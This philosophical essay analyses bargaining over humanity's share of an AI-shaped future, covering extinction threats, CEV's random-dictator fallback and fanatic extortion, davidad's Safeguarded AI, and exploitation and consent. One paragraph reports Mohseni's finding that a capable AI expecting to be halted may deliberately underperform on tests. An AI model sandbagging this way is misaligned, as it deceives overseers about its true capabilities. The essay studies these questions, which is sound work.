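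A threat of extinction is most valuable to a party that would otherwise have almost no bargaining power. If B could secure 90 per cent of the universe without A and leave her nothing, the Nash solution would give A only 3 per cent. If A could commit to destroying everything unless they agreed, both fallbacks would be worth zero and she would get a third.

B could benefit from the same kind of threat. The Earth is a tiny part of the universe, so a future confined to it is worth almost nothing to him, while A might value it at 0.3. If failed talks left humanity alive without the AI, A would get 47 per cent in an agreement. If B committed to launching an unsafe system when talks failed, the fallback would be worth zero to both and A's share would fall to a third.

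It therefore matters who would cause the extinction. When B says that a refusal will kill everyone, he may be warning A about developers he cannot control or describing what he would do himself. If B himself would race ahead, he can remove the danger by deciding not to, so it is odd for him to cite that danger as a reason why A must accept his terms. Nash's model predicts what B would gain from the threat, but that does not mean he has a right to make it.

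A threat works in this model only if the person who makes it has to carry it out. If A refused, B would have no reason to launch a machine that would kill him too, so A could call his bluff. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues share economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often people can bind themselves this way.

Trying to commit to a demand is also dangerous. The survey describes a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which the parties commit to demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. They can end up deadlocked, and increasing that loss does not necessarily make deadlock less likely. When the fallback is extinction, both parties have a strong reason to avoid such commitments.

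### What A can withhold

A stronger party's actions can make the fallback worse even if nobody makes an explicit threat. Mohseni's model of bargaining between humans and an AI uses δ for the fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans would lose if talks failed, through fighting or through competition for land, energy and materials. δ is 0 if the AI would leave humans alone and 1 if they would die out, but any loss can leave them with an agreement worse than the world before AI.

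Suppose humans would lose half, so their fallback falls from 0.63 to 0.32, and AI has made resources ten times as productive. Humans now need 10 per cent of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. But if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and still needs a little human help, it can offer them about 4 per cent and they will accept. If δ were 1, it could offer even less, as long as humans had enough to keep supplying the help it needed.

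In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about humans will leave them better off than before only if they have enough leverage over it. They can withhold something it needs, or they can damage it if talks fail. In the example, the output it would lose without human help and the output humans could destroy must together exceed 10 per cent of what it could produce. If the AI needed no human help, humans would have to be able to destroy more than 10 per cent by retaliating. As the AI becomes more capable, the same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of its output, so the leverage from threatening damage tends to disappear unless people's ability to do damage grows just as fast.

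If the AI remains a tool, B takes the AI's place in the model, and A's leverage depends on what B needs from her. Mohseni shows that if B could get even something essential from several similar groups, they would undercut one another until each got no more than its fallback. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could hold out much longer than everyone else.

For most people, refusing B's deal might change nothing, because B would go ahead without them. If A's refusal could prevent a safe launch and cause extinction, she must control something B cannot easily replace, which puts her in a strong position to ask for more than 0.3 per cent.

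Whether AI developers can stop without disaster bears directly on p. Mohseni's model assumes that they can, because it lets humans halt after a first period and keep the terms they already have. They halt if they expect to get less once the AI is more powerful, even when another agreement would have made continuing better for both sides. A binding promise of later terms would solve this, and it is most likely to work if the parties make it while humans still have leverage. Humans also have to know when to stop, but Mohseni finds that a capable AI that expects people to halt it may have a reason to perform badly on tests, whether or not it is aligned with them. He notes that developers can already get language models to underperform deliberately. His model also treats humanity as a single party, so no rival carries on after the others stop. An off switch lets B control the danger from his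 own AI but not the danger from his rivals, so only the rivals' part of p can support his claim that A has no choice.

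## Can an agreed future be worse than extinction for some people?

In the main example, A doesn't mind what B does with his part of the universe, so no agreement can leave her worse off than extinction. But if B used his part to torment her or people she cares about, her utility could fall below zero. Whether she would agree to such a future depends on the fallback. If an AI bargains on people's behalf, its designers can choose a fallback that will never happen and only guides the bargaining. One popular fallback lets a few hateful people dictate terms to everyone else.

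### The parliament and the lottery

Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord first proposed the procedure in 2009 as advice for a person unsure which moral theory is right, according to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote. They must act as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, although no lottery takes place. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) base their preferred version on this idea, which they call proportional chances voting.

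The imaginary lottery gives a majority a reason to compromise. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) describes what could happen without it. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would find it mildly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Under any voting rule that always picks an option able to beat every other one head to head, the AI would hurt the minority in this way. In ordinary politics, a majority that cared so little would never risk a civil war over it, but with an all-powerful AI behind it, there is no such risk. If delegates believe that the minority might win a lottery, the majority backs down at once.

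In 2016, the Arbital page on CEV adopted the parliament to settle disagreements between people, with delegates representing billions of extrapolated humans instead of moral theories. Cederborg calls this parliamentarian CEV. Its fallback is the random-dictator baseline, in which one randomly chosen party decides everything.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) formally defines this fallback as a lottery in which each party's favourite option comes about with a probability equal to that party's weight. The paper also lists two other candidates, one that combines the lowest utility available to each party and one fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. Since moral theories don't literally bargain, there is no fact about what would happen if their talks failed, and a theorist can pick whichever fallback gives sensible answers. Extinction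 is different because B presents it as a prediction of what would happen if bargaining failed.

The lottery becomes a problem when one party wants to hurt another. Between A and B, it looks harmless. Each has an even chance of getting the whole universe, so the fallback is worth 0.5 to each, and the Nash solution gives A 37 per cent of the universe instead of 33.

### How a few fanatics get their way

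In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so nothing goes wrong in the extrapolation. He then supposes that a tiny number of fanatics consider everyone else heretics and sincerely want the AI to hurt heretics as much as it can.

The argument is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose one person in a million is a fanatic. Each heretic scores her favourite future at 1, extinction at 0 and the maximum punishment at minus one billion. If the delegates can't agree, they expect a one-in-a-million chance that a fanatic wins the lottery and orders the maximum punishment. To a heretic, the lottery is worth

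0.999999 × 1 − 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ −999.

Her delegate will therefore accept a lesser punishment, as long as it is less than 999 times as bad as her favourite future is good. The fanatics' delegates are happy to offer one, because they would much rather have a lesser punishment for certain than a one-in-a-million chance of the maximum. Nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

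The heretics made this concession to avoid a lottery that was never going to happen. If votes had simply been counted, the fanatics would have had one in a million.

The lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic will care about them as much as she can care about anything, and torments each of them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. A reader of the post suggested a smaller example to make the same point. Suppose four of five people value a share of a cake at 1 and a hard spanking at −10, and the fifth is a sadist. A lottery with an 80% chance of cake and a 20% chance of the hard spanking is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 to each of the four. They would do better to let the sadist eat all the cake and accept a lighter spanking worth −1.

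### One per cent is enough

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. He supposes that 1 per cent of people would create hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, the random-dictator baseline is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

Receiving nothing is worth zero, which is better than harm. The 1 per cent can therefore demand the whole future in return for doing no harm, and the other 99 per cent will agree.

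More generally, if hell is h times as bad as heaven is good, the baseline has negative value for everyone else when the would-be tormentors make up more than 1/(1 + h) of the population.

| How many times as bad hell is as heaven is good | Share of people needed to take everything | Number out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 billion |
| 10 | 9.1% | 727 million |
| 100 | 0.99% | 79 million |
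| 10,000 | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 8,000 |

A could doubt B's threat to launch the machine, because it would kill B too. The people in Yudkowsky's note aren't bluffing, because they want the harm for its own sake, and the parliament's rules guarantee them a chance of getting it, at least in theory. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to be trusted to implement CEV.

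When the fallback is extinction, this kind of extortion fails. Individual rationality rules out a future worth −999, or even −0.01, to a heretic who would otherwise get zero. The threat of extinction has so far made it easy for B to offer A very little, but here it limits how badly anyone can treat her. The limit holds only if the AI can't go ahead without her consent. It also has to apply to each person separately, because a representative bargaining for a whole country might sacrifice a few of its citizens.

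### If B's projects hurt A

To see the difference between the two fallbacks, suppose A's utility is

√x − h(1 − x)

where h measures how much she suffers from what B does with his share. At h = 0.2, a universe entirely under B's control is worth −0.2 to her. Setting her utility to zero gives s² + 5s − 1 = 0, where s is √x, so s ≈ 0.193. She gains over extinction only if she gets at least 3.7 per cent of the universe. B's offer of 0.3 per cent is now worth −0.14 to her, and even 1 per cent is worth −0.10. By her own preferences, she would rather everyone died.

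| Harm from B's projects (h) | Smallest share A prefers to extinction | Nash solution if the fallback is extinction | Nash solution if the fallback is a random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 33% (utility 0.58) | 37% (utility 0.61) |
| 0.2 | 3.7% | 43% (utility 0.54) | 39% (utility 0.51) |
| 1 | 38% | 68% (utility 0.51) | 44% (utility 0.10) |
| 3 | 72% | 86% (utility 0.50) | 47% (utility −0.90) |

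When extinction is the fallback, A's share rises steeply with h and her utility barely falls, so B bears nearly all of the loss from the harm his projects do. When the lottery is the fallback, A bears the loss, because the worse B's projects are for her, the more she will concede to avoid the chance that he gets everything. At h = 3, she agrees to a future she considers much worse than extinction.

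This can happen even if B isn't cruel. He might be a scientist who wants to run enormous simulations and doesn't care whether the creatures in them suffer, while A can't bear the thought of it.

When extinction is the fallback, A perversely gets more of the universe the more she minds what B does. If the AI relies on people's own reports of how much they mind, she has a reason to exaggerate. Even if it doesn't, the most easily offended people get the most. Someone offended enough could prefer extinction to every possible agreement and refuse them all.

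### One person can block everything

In his exchanges with other writers, Cederborg describes a man called Gregg, who believes that an AI powerful enough to punish heretics has a moral duty to do so. Gregg would rather have no such AI than one that neglects this duty, and no share of the universe would change his mind. Dave, a heretic by Gregg's standards, would rather have no AI than one that punishes him. If the fallback is a world without the AI, any AI would be worse than the fallback for one of them, so there is none that everyone could agree to.

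Gregg may be very unusual, but humanity is large. If each of 8 billion people independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of being like him, there will be eight such people on average, and the chance that there are none is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8,000,000,000) ≈ e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 per cent. If the chance were one in a trillion, there would be about a 99 per cent chance that nobody was like Gregg. Unanimity among billions of people therefore depends on how common the most extreme opinions are, which is exactly what surveys are worst at measuring.

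When the fallback is extinction, Gregg can block an agreement only if he prefers everyone's death to an AI that shows mercy, and fewer people would go that far. Cederborg accepts that survival instinct would change some fanatics' minds, but thinks others would rather have the world destroyed than ruled by something they consider evil. Gentler people who rank extinction above every available future, such as some of the pessimists discussed earlier, could also block an agreement.

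### Davidad's proposal

The exchange about Gregg began with *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), in which the researcher known as davidad outlines a proposal called Safeguarded AI. It would keep a superintelligent system confined and accept from it only plans for limited tasks, each with a proof that it meets an agreed safety specification. Davidad thinks we have a duty to propose plans that come as close as possible to making every citizen better off in a fair way. To find them, he would collect specifications from everyone with a stake and look for the Nash solution "with respect to the random dictator policy".

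Cederborg objected that this fallback would hand the outcome to fanatics, as in parliamentarian CEV. Davidad replied that his random dictator, picked by lottery, could choose only among futures that leave nobody worse off than they would be without superintelligence. Tormenting heretics would make them worse off, so the dictator could not choose a future that included it.

This answers the original objection, but it gives Gregg his veto, and Cederborg replied that the list would be empty. He imagined Gregg and another man, Jeff, who both oppose anything that improves a heretic's life but disagree about who the heretics are. If everyone is a heretic to at least one of them, nobody's life can improve without one of them objecting. In a later post, Cederborg extends this to every large group of people, arguing that whatever a powerful AI does, including nothing, somebody will think it makes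 things worse.

Davidad only asks for plans "as close as possible" to benefiting everyone, so a few objectors need not block a plan. As a separate safeguard, his proposal requires the safety specification to rule out violations of people's natural boundaries. But if some people can be overruled, someone has to decide whose objections count.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that spite would usually block agreement, and gave an example. Nine heretics and one fanatic have a button that makes up to twenty cakes. Each cake a heretic gets annoys the fanatic as much as a cake of his own pleases him. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1, so everyone is better off.

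The example also shows how much he gains from his spite. He is one person in ten but gets more than half of the cake, because he has to receive at least as much as all the heretics put together. If there were k such people, each would need as much as the heretics' total, so the heretics could have at most 1/(k + 1) of the new cake. Eight such people could take eight ninths of it, even in a population of billions. Cederborg expects something similar if designers leave out people like Gregg, whom nothing can satisfy. The most influential people would then be those who are almost as hostile but will still accept a deal, and they might demand that other people be treated in certain ways instead of asking for cake.

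The same participant suggested changing the fallback to a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. If Gregg objects to a merciful AI existing at all, that objection would then apply to the fallback too, so it would no longer count against any particular agreement. Cederborg answered that somebody else might regard an AI that never acts as just a thing, and object only once it does something. The participant rightly found this second objector less convincing than Gregg, but Cederborg's argument requires only one such person among billions.

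Critch has suggested a fallback based on boundaries, roughly the lines between each person and the rest of the world, which others may not cross without consent. People might treat this fallback as already agreed, even if they have never communicated, because each of them can work out that the others would accept it. Cederborg objects that a group containing Gregg and Jeff can't have agreed to this either, because Gregg and Jeff each think some people's boundaries deserve no respect. His objection shows that respect for boundaries can't rest on unanimous consent, but not that respecting them is wrong. Most people would not think a torturer's refusal to sign a law against torture counts against the law.

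### Adding up utilities instead

Gregg couldn't block a decision made by summing utilities, because it needs nobody's consent. But some ways of putting people's utilities on a common scale give the most unusual people the most influence. One method rescales each person's utilities so that they all have the same variance across the available options. Cederborg imagines someone who thinks every possible future is equally worthless except one. With N options, this method places that person's favourite about √N above the others. For someone who finds half of the options good and half bad, the gap between good and bad is only 2. The person with one favourite can therefore outweigh 8 billion such people once there are more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, and a powerful AI would have vastly more.

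The normalised sum that Peitler and Schlag favour avoids this problem, because it rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. It is still vulnerable to the fanatics if the maximum punishment is one of the options that set the scale. In the earlier example, each heretic's utilities would run from minus one billion to 1 before rescaling. A lesser punishment worth −400 would lower her rescaled score by only 0.0000004, and the million or so heretics for every fanatic would together lose about 0.4. If the lesser punishment takes the fanatic halfway from no punishment to the maximum, he gains 0.5, so punishing everyone gives the higher sum.

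Removing every option that is worse than extinction for someone would shorten the heretics' scale and protect them, but it would also bring back the veto, because anyone could block an option they rank below extinction.

### Preferences about other people

In his 2023 post, Cederborg proposes to fix this by changing which preferences the AI considers. The AI would ignore a preference about any person unless the preference expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI's taking it into account. A fanatic who won the lottery could then no longer order the AI to torture heretics, so the heretics' delegates would not need to make concessions to prevent it.

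Cederborg considers this kind of protection necessary but not sufficient. In his view, the underlying fault in parliamentarian CEV, and in every other plan for an AI to do what a group wants, is that each person has practically no influence over the AI's goals for her. Billions of other people decide those goals, and a clever AI will find a way to achieve them. This is more worrying than being outvoted on a tax or a road, because no court or rival party could restrain the AI afterwards.

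The rule depends on a standard for what counts as concern. Inquisitors sometimes claimed to hurt heretics in order to save their souls. If sincerity were enough, a fanatic who believed this would pass the test. The AI would need either to have its own view of what is good for A or to treat her approval as decisive in both cases.

The rule also doesn't help when B harms A without thinking about her. If he wants simulations full of suffering creatures, his preference is about the simulations, so it still counts. At h = 3, A would still accept a future worth −0.90 if they bargained from the lottery, so she would need the better fallback as well as the rule.

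People who don't yet exist are even less safe, because the rule protects only those whose wishes the AI consults. The Arbital page calls a related case the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90 per cent of people, even after extrapolation, would happily own artificial people as slaves, and the slaves had no delegates. As a possible safeguard, the page suggests extrapolating the people who contributed to the project and letting them vote yes or no on the result of extrapolating all humankind. If they vote no, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down safely. The slaves' freedom then depends on whether the contributors care about them, and the contributors gain a veto that nobody else has.

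It is also unclear whether Cederborg's rule would remove Gregg's veto, though Cederborg believes it would. Dave can have Gregg's wish ignored if the wish is for Dave to suffer. But Gregg might answer that he objects to an immoral AI being in charge of the world, and that Dave is only an example of its failings. When the other participant in the exchange suggested ignoring any wish for someone else to be worse off, Cederborg himself replied that this would not stop people from demanding a particular kind of AI.

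If the AI ignores such an objection on the grounds that it is really about Dave, it might by the same reasoning ignore A's horror at B's simulations, since she isn't in them either. A would then lose her 3.7 per cent minimum, just as Gregg would lose his veto. Both have strong preferences about what happens to somebody else, but A wants to prevent suffering and Gregg wants to cause it. A rule could treat them differently only by taking a side on a moral question that bargaining theory tries to avoid.

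### Are fanatics rare, and would they change their minds?

Under the random-dictator baseline, even a few fanatics who want eternal torment for other people could matter. If hell is a million times as bad as heaven is good, 8,000 of them are enough, so the common reply that such people are too rare to matter is weak. A better defence is that hell might not be so much worse than heaven. Evolution may have made humans capable of more pain than pleasure, but an AI could design minds whose best experiences are as good as their worst are bad. The fanatics would then need to be half of the population. This defence helps only if the people doing the bargaining also weigh bliss and torment equally, and someone offered a million years of bliss in exchange for one year of torture might well refuse.

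Such wishes may not be rare. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. Respondents counted as wanting a hell only if they agreed that people should create one if none exists, and that the wicked should suffer terribly there without end. They also had to answer "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent met all these conditions, compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

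The survey averaged about 180 people per country, so the percentages are rough, and agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences for the respondent. Most of these respondents probably had murderers and tyrants in mind, whereas Cederborg's fanatics would punish nearly everyone. But anyone the respondents consider evil would have reason to fear the lottery. If that person faced an 11 per cent chance of a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the random-dictator baseline would be worth about −10 to them.

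Defenders of CEV can answer that the AI would act on people's extrapolated wishes, not their survey answers, and that a wish to punish heretics often rests on beliefs about God that might turn out to be false. Some fanatics would surely change their minds. However, the paper reporting the survey warns that fanatics might still endorse their values after extrapolation. Cederborg adds that Gregg's view may be unusually stable because it is so simple. It rests on a direct conviction that an AI that lets the guilty go free is evil, so there is no long argument for a new fact to refute.

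Extrapolation helps less when it has to change more people. If there were eight people like Gregg and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of changing his mind, there would be a 99 per cent chance that all eight would. But 11 per cent of humanity is 880 million people. If extrapolation changed all but one in a million of them, 880 would still want a hell, though not all of them would prefer no AI to an AI that didn't create one.

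Designers could keep adjusting the method of extrapolation until nobody like Gregg was left. Cederborg thinks this would be a mistake, because a method built to make Gregg harmless might change other people in ways nobody intended. He would rather extrapolate Gregg honestly and give Dave a say over any wish that concerns Dave.

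## Is an unfair agreement acceptable because everyone gains from it?

Suppose B's offer is final, everyone will die if A refuses it, and nothing B does with his part of the universe hurts her. Someone might argue that she then has to take her 0.3 per cent, however unfair it is. The argument has three premises:

1. Everyone prefers the agreement to extinction.
2. Nothing else is available.
3. It is wrong to refuse something that benefits everyone and harms no one.

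If all three premises are true, A does wrong by refusing. The first holds as long as nobody's life under the agreement would be worse than death. The second is harder to assess, even if refusal would certainly lead to extinction, because it can be true of one party and false of the other. A can only accept or refuse, but B could have offered her a third of the universe, or half, and everyone would have survived.

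The argument is therefore only about what A should do. Even if it succeeds, B needs a different argument to defend making such an offer, perhaps that A can't complain about an offer that leaves her better off than no offer would.

### Equality by extinction

The third premise gets much of its appeal from the Pareto principle, the unanimity condition that Harsanyi imposed on his planner. Under this principle, one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. Anyone who rejects the principle has to accept that an outcome can be worse even though it is worse for nobody. But the principle only ranks outcomes, and it ranks very few of them. B's deal and an equal split are both better than extinction, but the principle can't rank them against each other, because B prefers his deal and A prefers the split. An outcome can also be better without A having a duty to bring it about.

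Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection also supports the premise. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit considers people who think inequality is bad in itself. If some people are blind and others can see, those who hold this view seem to have to say that blinding the sighted would be an improvement in one respect, although it would help nobody. Extinction is the most extreme case of levelling down, since it makes A and B equal by leaving both with nothing. If A refused B's deal only because it gives him so much more than her, she would be closing the gap by killing everyone.

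Egalitarians usually answer the levelling-down objection by saying that equality is one value among several, so extinction could be better in one respect and far worse overall. This defends their view well, but it gives A no reason to refuse B's deal. Parfit's distinction between two kinds of egalitarian is more useful to her. Some think inequality makes an outcome worse, and the objection applies to them. Others object to inequality only when somebody has brought it about unjustly. If A takes the second view, she can accept that the deal is a far better outcome than extinction and still complain about how B is treating her. The objection therefore supports the claim that the deal is better than extinction, but it doesn't help B show that he may impose it.

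### Yudkowsky on being outvoted and being dead

One remark in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay sounds like an endorsement of the whole argument. Under CEV, a majority could overrule a minority. He imagines discovering later that he is among the 5 per cent of people whose considered philosophy is pure libertarianism, and that he threw away the only chance to free humanity. He responds, "the hell with it. Better than being dead."

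Yudkowsky makes this remark while explaining why he wouldn't start with an AI that grants each individual their own wish. He thinks people could later move from a collective system to an individual one but could never go back, so a programmer who isn't sure which is right should begin with the collective one. He is talking about a loss he might suffer himself, under a procedure that gives him the same say as everyone else and whose result he can't predict. In A's case, B wrote the terms and knows whom they favour, and someone else bears the loss. The remark therefore supports the claim that losing is better than dying, but it is weak support for letting the winner write the rules.

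Later in the essay, a questioner says this remark makes him uncomfortable. Yudkowsky won't write a bill of rights into the AI himself, but in reply he guesses that people's extrapolated wishes would produce one, ruling out certain "deadly darknesses" that he doesn't specify. It might bind all later generations, because "we would sooner destroy ourselves" than let such things happen.

This second remark bears on the first premise because it allows that some futures, perhaps a universe full of torment, are worse than extinction. But a universe in which A has a small share and a decent life is much closer to the libertarian's disappointment than to torment. The two remarks are compatible, and we can't infer from either how B should behave when he could easily offer more.

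### Saving one child when you could save two

In 2017, the philosopher Joe Horton described a puzzle about rescues that bears on B's conduct. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) presents it this way. Two children are in deadly danger, and a rescuer can do nothing, save one child and lose both arms, or save both children and lose both arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, but wrong to save only one child, because saving the other would require no further sacrifice. If both judgments are right, it seems to follow that a rescuer who isn't going to save both children ought to save neither, which is hard to believe.

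An offer is not permissible merely because it is better than extinction for both parties. Saving one of two children is worse for neither child than doing nothing, and it is much better for one of them. Most people still judge it wrong, because the rescuer could have saved both with the same sacrifice. An exact parallel would be an agreement in which B kept half of the universe, gave A 0.3 per cent and left the rest idle. Both would be better off than under extinction, but B could have given A the idle part without giving up anything himself, which would have raised her utility from 0.056 to 0.71.

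B can reply that his actual offer wastes nothing. Moving to the Nash split would reduce his utility from 0.997 to 0.667, whereas the rescuer could save the second child at no further loss to himself. The puzzle alone therefore doesn't show that B's deal is wrong. But B lacks the rescuer's excuse for doing nothing. The rescuer would lose both arms by saving the children, while every agreement that gives B something leaves him better off than extinction.

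Horton's own solution is that a rescuer who is willing to lose both arms to save one child has a duty to save both children, while a rescuer who is unwilling to lose them for anyone may do nothing. Pummer finds it odd that the unwilling person should be required to do less. He also points out that, on this view, nobody who makes a sacrifice to help others ever does more than their duty.

Pummer thinks an act can be wrong and yet permissible if one isn't going to do something better. In his clearest example, one button saves a hundred children, and a second saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button drops the rescuer into a pit of red-hot coals. It is wrong to press the first button and let the child lose a foot for no reason. But it would be absurd to tell someone who wasn't going to press the second that they ought to let a hundred children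 die.

Pummer thinks the duty is stricter when a rescue requires no sacrifice. The rescuer ought to save both children, and if he isn't going to save both, he ought to save one. If that is right, B ought to make a fair offer, and if he isn't going to, he ought to make the unfair one instead of letting everyone die. This doesn't make the unfair offer acceptable. Pummer observes that someone who is going to commit murder ought to do it gently, but that doesn't make gentle murder permissible.

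The children have no decision to make, so the puzzle is relevant only to what B may impose, not to whether A must accept.

### Exploitation that benefits its victim

If B's offer wastes nothing, the objection to it has to be that it is unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and gives the example of a seller who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker gains, because her life is worth far more to her than $1,000. She is better off than if they had never met but worse off than if he had charged a fair price, so whether he harms her depends on which of these we compare with. Similarly, B's deal leaves A 0.056 above extinction but 0.52 below the Nash split, so "harms no one" in the third premise is true only if we compare the deal with extinction.

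The seller's best defence is a principle that the philosopher Alan Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, notes that Wertheimer himself rejected it. According to this claim, a deal between two people can't be morally worse than no deal, as long as four conditions hold:

- The stronger party has a right not to deal with the other at all.
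- Both parties gain.
- Both consent.
- The deal harms nobody else.

People use the argument that everyone gains to defend traders who sell electrical generators at inflated prices after a disaster. We don't usually blame traders who stay at home, and customers are better off with an expensive generator than with none.

B's offer fails the first condition. He has no right to let everyone die when he could save them and himself without giving anything up. Doing nothing would be monstrous, so being no worse than doing nothing is a very poor defence of his offer. The blog post *Exploitation, Social Justice* makes a related point about ordinary cases. If exploiting vulnerable people seems no worse than neglecting them, that may mean exploitation is less bad than we thought, but it may also mean neglect is worse.

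B's position would be stronger if he did have a right to stay out of the matter. Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, discusses a case of this kind. Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. An employer could give him the money, but instead offers it for working 100 days in a sweatshop, 16 hours a day with no days off, and Bob gladly agrees. It seems wrong for the employer to exploit Bob but permissible to keep the money, even though keeping it would be worse for Bob.

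Horton answers that keeping the money is also wrong. Bob's labour is worth much more than $1,000, so the employer could improve the conditions until the profit disappeared. That would save Bob's sight at no cost, and Horton thinks it is wrong not to spare someone a serious harm when nobody would lose anything by it. But using this reasoning to set terms for A and B has a strange result. B gains nothing over extinction only if he gets none of the universe, so the equivalent of the employer's no-profit deal would give A all of it. Horton's principle gives a good reason why B must save everyone, but it is a poor guide to how he should then divide the universe.

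In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz objects that an exploiter may have no way to break even. He mentions foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong, who may work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave the country if they can't find a new employer within two weeks of quitting. The government probably has little idea which terms would let it break even, but the arrangement still seems exploitative.

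Muñoz solves the puzzle by distinguishing reasons from prerogatives. A prerogative makes an option permissible without making it better. The employer has a prerogative to keep the $1,000, because people don't have to make every sacrifice that would help others. It doesn't follow that the employer has a prerogative to help Bob on exploitative terms. Likewise, even if B had a right to have nothing to do with A, that wouldn't give him a right to rescue her in return for 99.7 per cent of the universe.

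This explains how a deal that benefits everyone could be wrong, but Muñoz admits that it doesn't explain why such a deal is wrong. After all, fair terms would cost the exploiter the profit. B might add that he runs a company and owes its shareholders the best terms he can get. Hughes argues in *Exploitation, Deontological Constraints, and Shareholder Theory* that anyone who holds that view of business should also accept moral limits on exploitation, even when both sides benefit and consent.

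### What would make B's terms unfair?

The hiker's case is a counterexample to the idea that the parties should gain equally. If she values her life at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller, she gets 99.9 per cent of their combined gain, so by that standard she is exploiting him.

The same difficulty could arise for A. Suppose that a share of 0.3 per cent would give long and good lives to everyone she cares about, so that her utility rises steadily to 0.9 at that share and then slowly to 1 if she gets the whole universe. The Nash solution would then give her exactly 0.3 per cent, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution about 9 per cent. B could defend his offer as the Nash split, but with her original preferences the same offer gives her only a tenth of her Nash utility. We therefore can't tell from the size of A's share whether the terms are unfair unless we also know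 what she wants.

Another suggestion is to judge fairness by market prices. John Locke thought that if an anchor normally sells for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one. Wertheimer uses the price people would pay in a hypothetical competitive market. Richard points out in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* that defenders of low wages also rely on this idea, so refuting the nonworseness claim doesn't completely defeat them. But nobody can look up the market price of a share in the future. If several developers needed A's consent, they would bid her share up, and if several groups like hers competed for a place in B's plan, they would bid it down.

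The bargaining solutions are a third possible standard. They at least give an answer, but they ignore how each party came to its starting position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller whose hotel room has been burgled and who has only a phone left to sell. With more time she might get $1,000 for it, but she needs money now and can find only one buyer. Her desperation lowers the price she will accept, which also lowers the price under the Nash solution.

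### Consent when the alternative is death

B may say that the agreement is acceptable because A consented to it. A can reply that she had no real choice, but having no good alternative doesn't always invalidate consent. Patients, for example, validly consent to operations they need to stay alive. Ferguson argues in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* that consent is valid in many standard examples of exploitation. If valid consent also makes an act permissible, the exploitation in these examples is not wrong.

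But the surgeon differs from B because she didn't cause the illness and isn't withholding the operation to get something she has no right to demand. Many philosophers think that someone with a duty to help is coercing the other person if he threatens not to help unless he gets paid. If A is drowning and B demands $100,000 to pull her out, her promise to pay is weak evidence that the price is fair. B has a duty to prevent extinction if he can do so without giving anything up, so he can't treat preventing it as a favour for which A owes him something.

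Ferguson's argument is more persuasive if B has no such duty, or if he is passing on a danger that he can't reduce on any other terms. A's consent could then be valid even though she is frightened. But her consent doesn't bind the billions of other people the agreement affects, and a representative who signs for them may not have asked them.

Consent may also count for less than B hopes once the danger has passed. According to *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?*, an exploiter can't defeat a victim's claim to redress by pointing out that she benefited and consented. So A could accept B's terms to save everyone and claim compensation later. That option would normally weaken the case for refusing, but if an AI enforces the terms permanently, no court will be able to hear her claim. An agreement that allowed for later correction would therefore be easier to justify.

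### Did B cause the danger?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argues that bargaining can produce fair terms only if nobody has improved their starting position by making someone else's worse. To test whether one person has made another worse off, we compare what the second person has with what she would have had if the first had been absent.

Gauthier tells a story about masters who keep their slaves working by force. Force is expensive, so a master suggests freeing the slaves in return for their agreement to keep serving. Everyone would gain, because the masters would no longer pay for guards and the slaves would escape the whip. But once the force is gone, the former slaves have no good reason to keep serving. They agreed only because the masters had made their alternative so bad.

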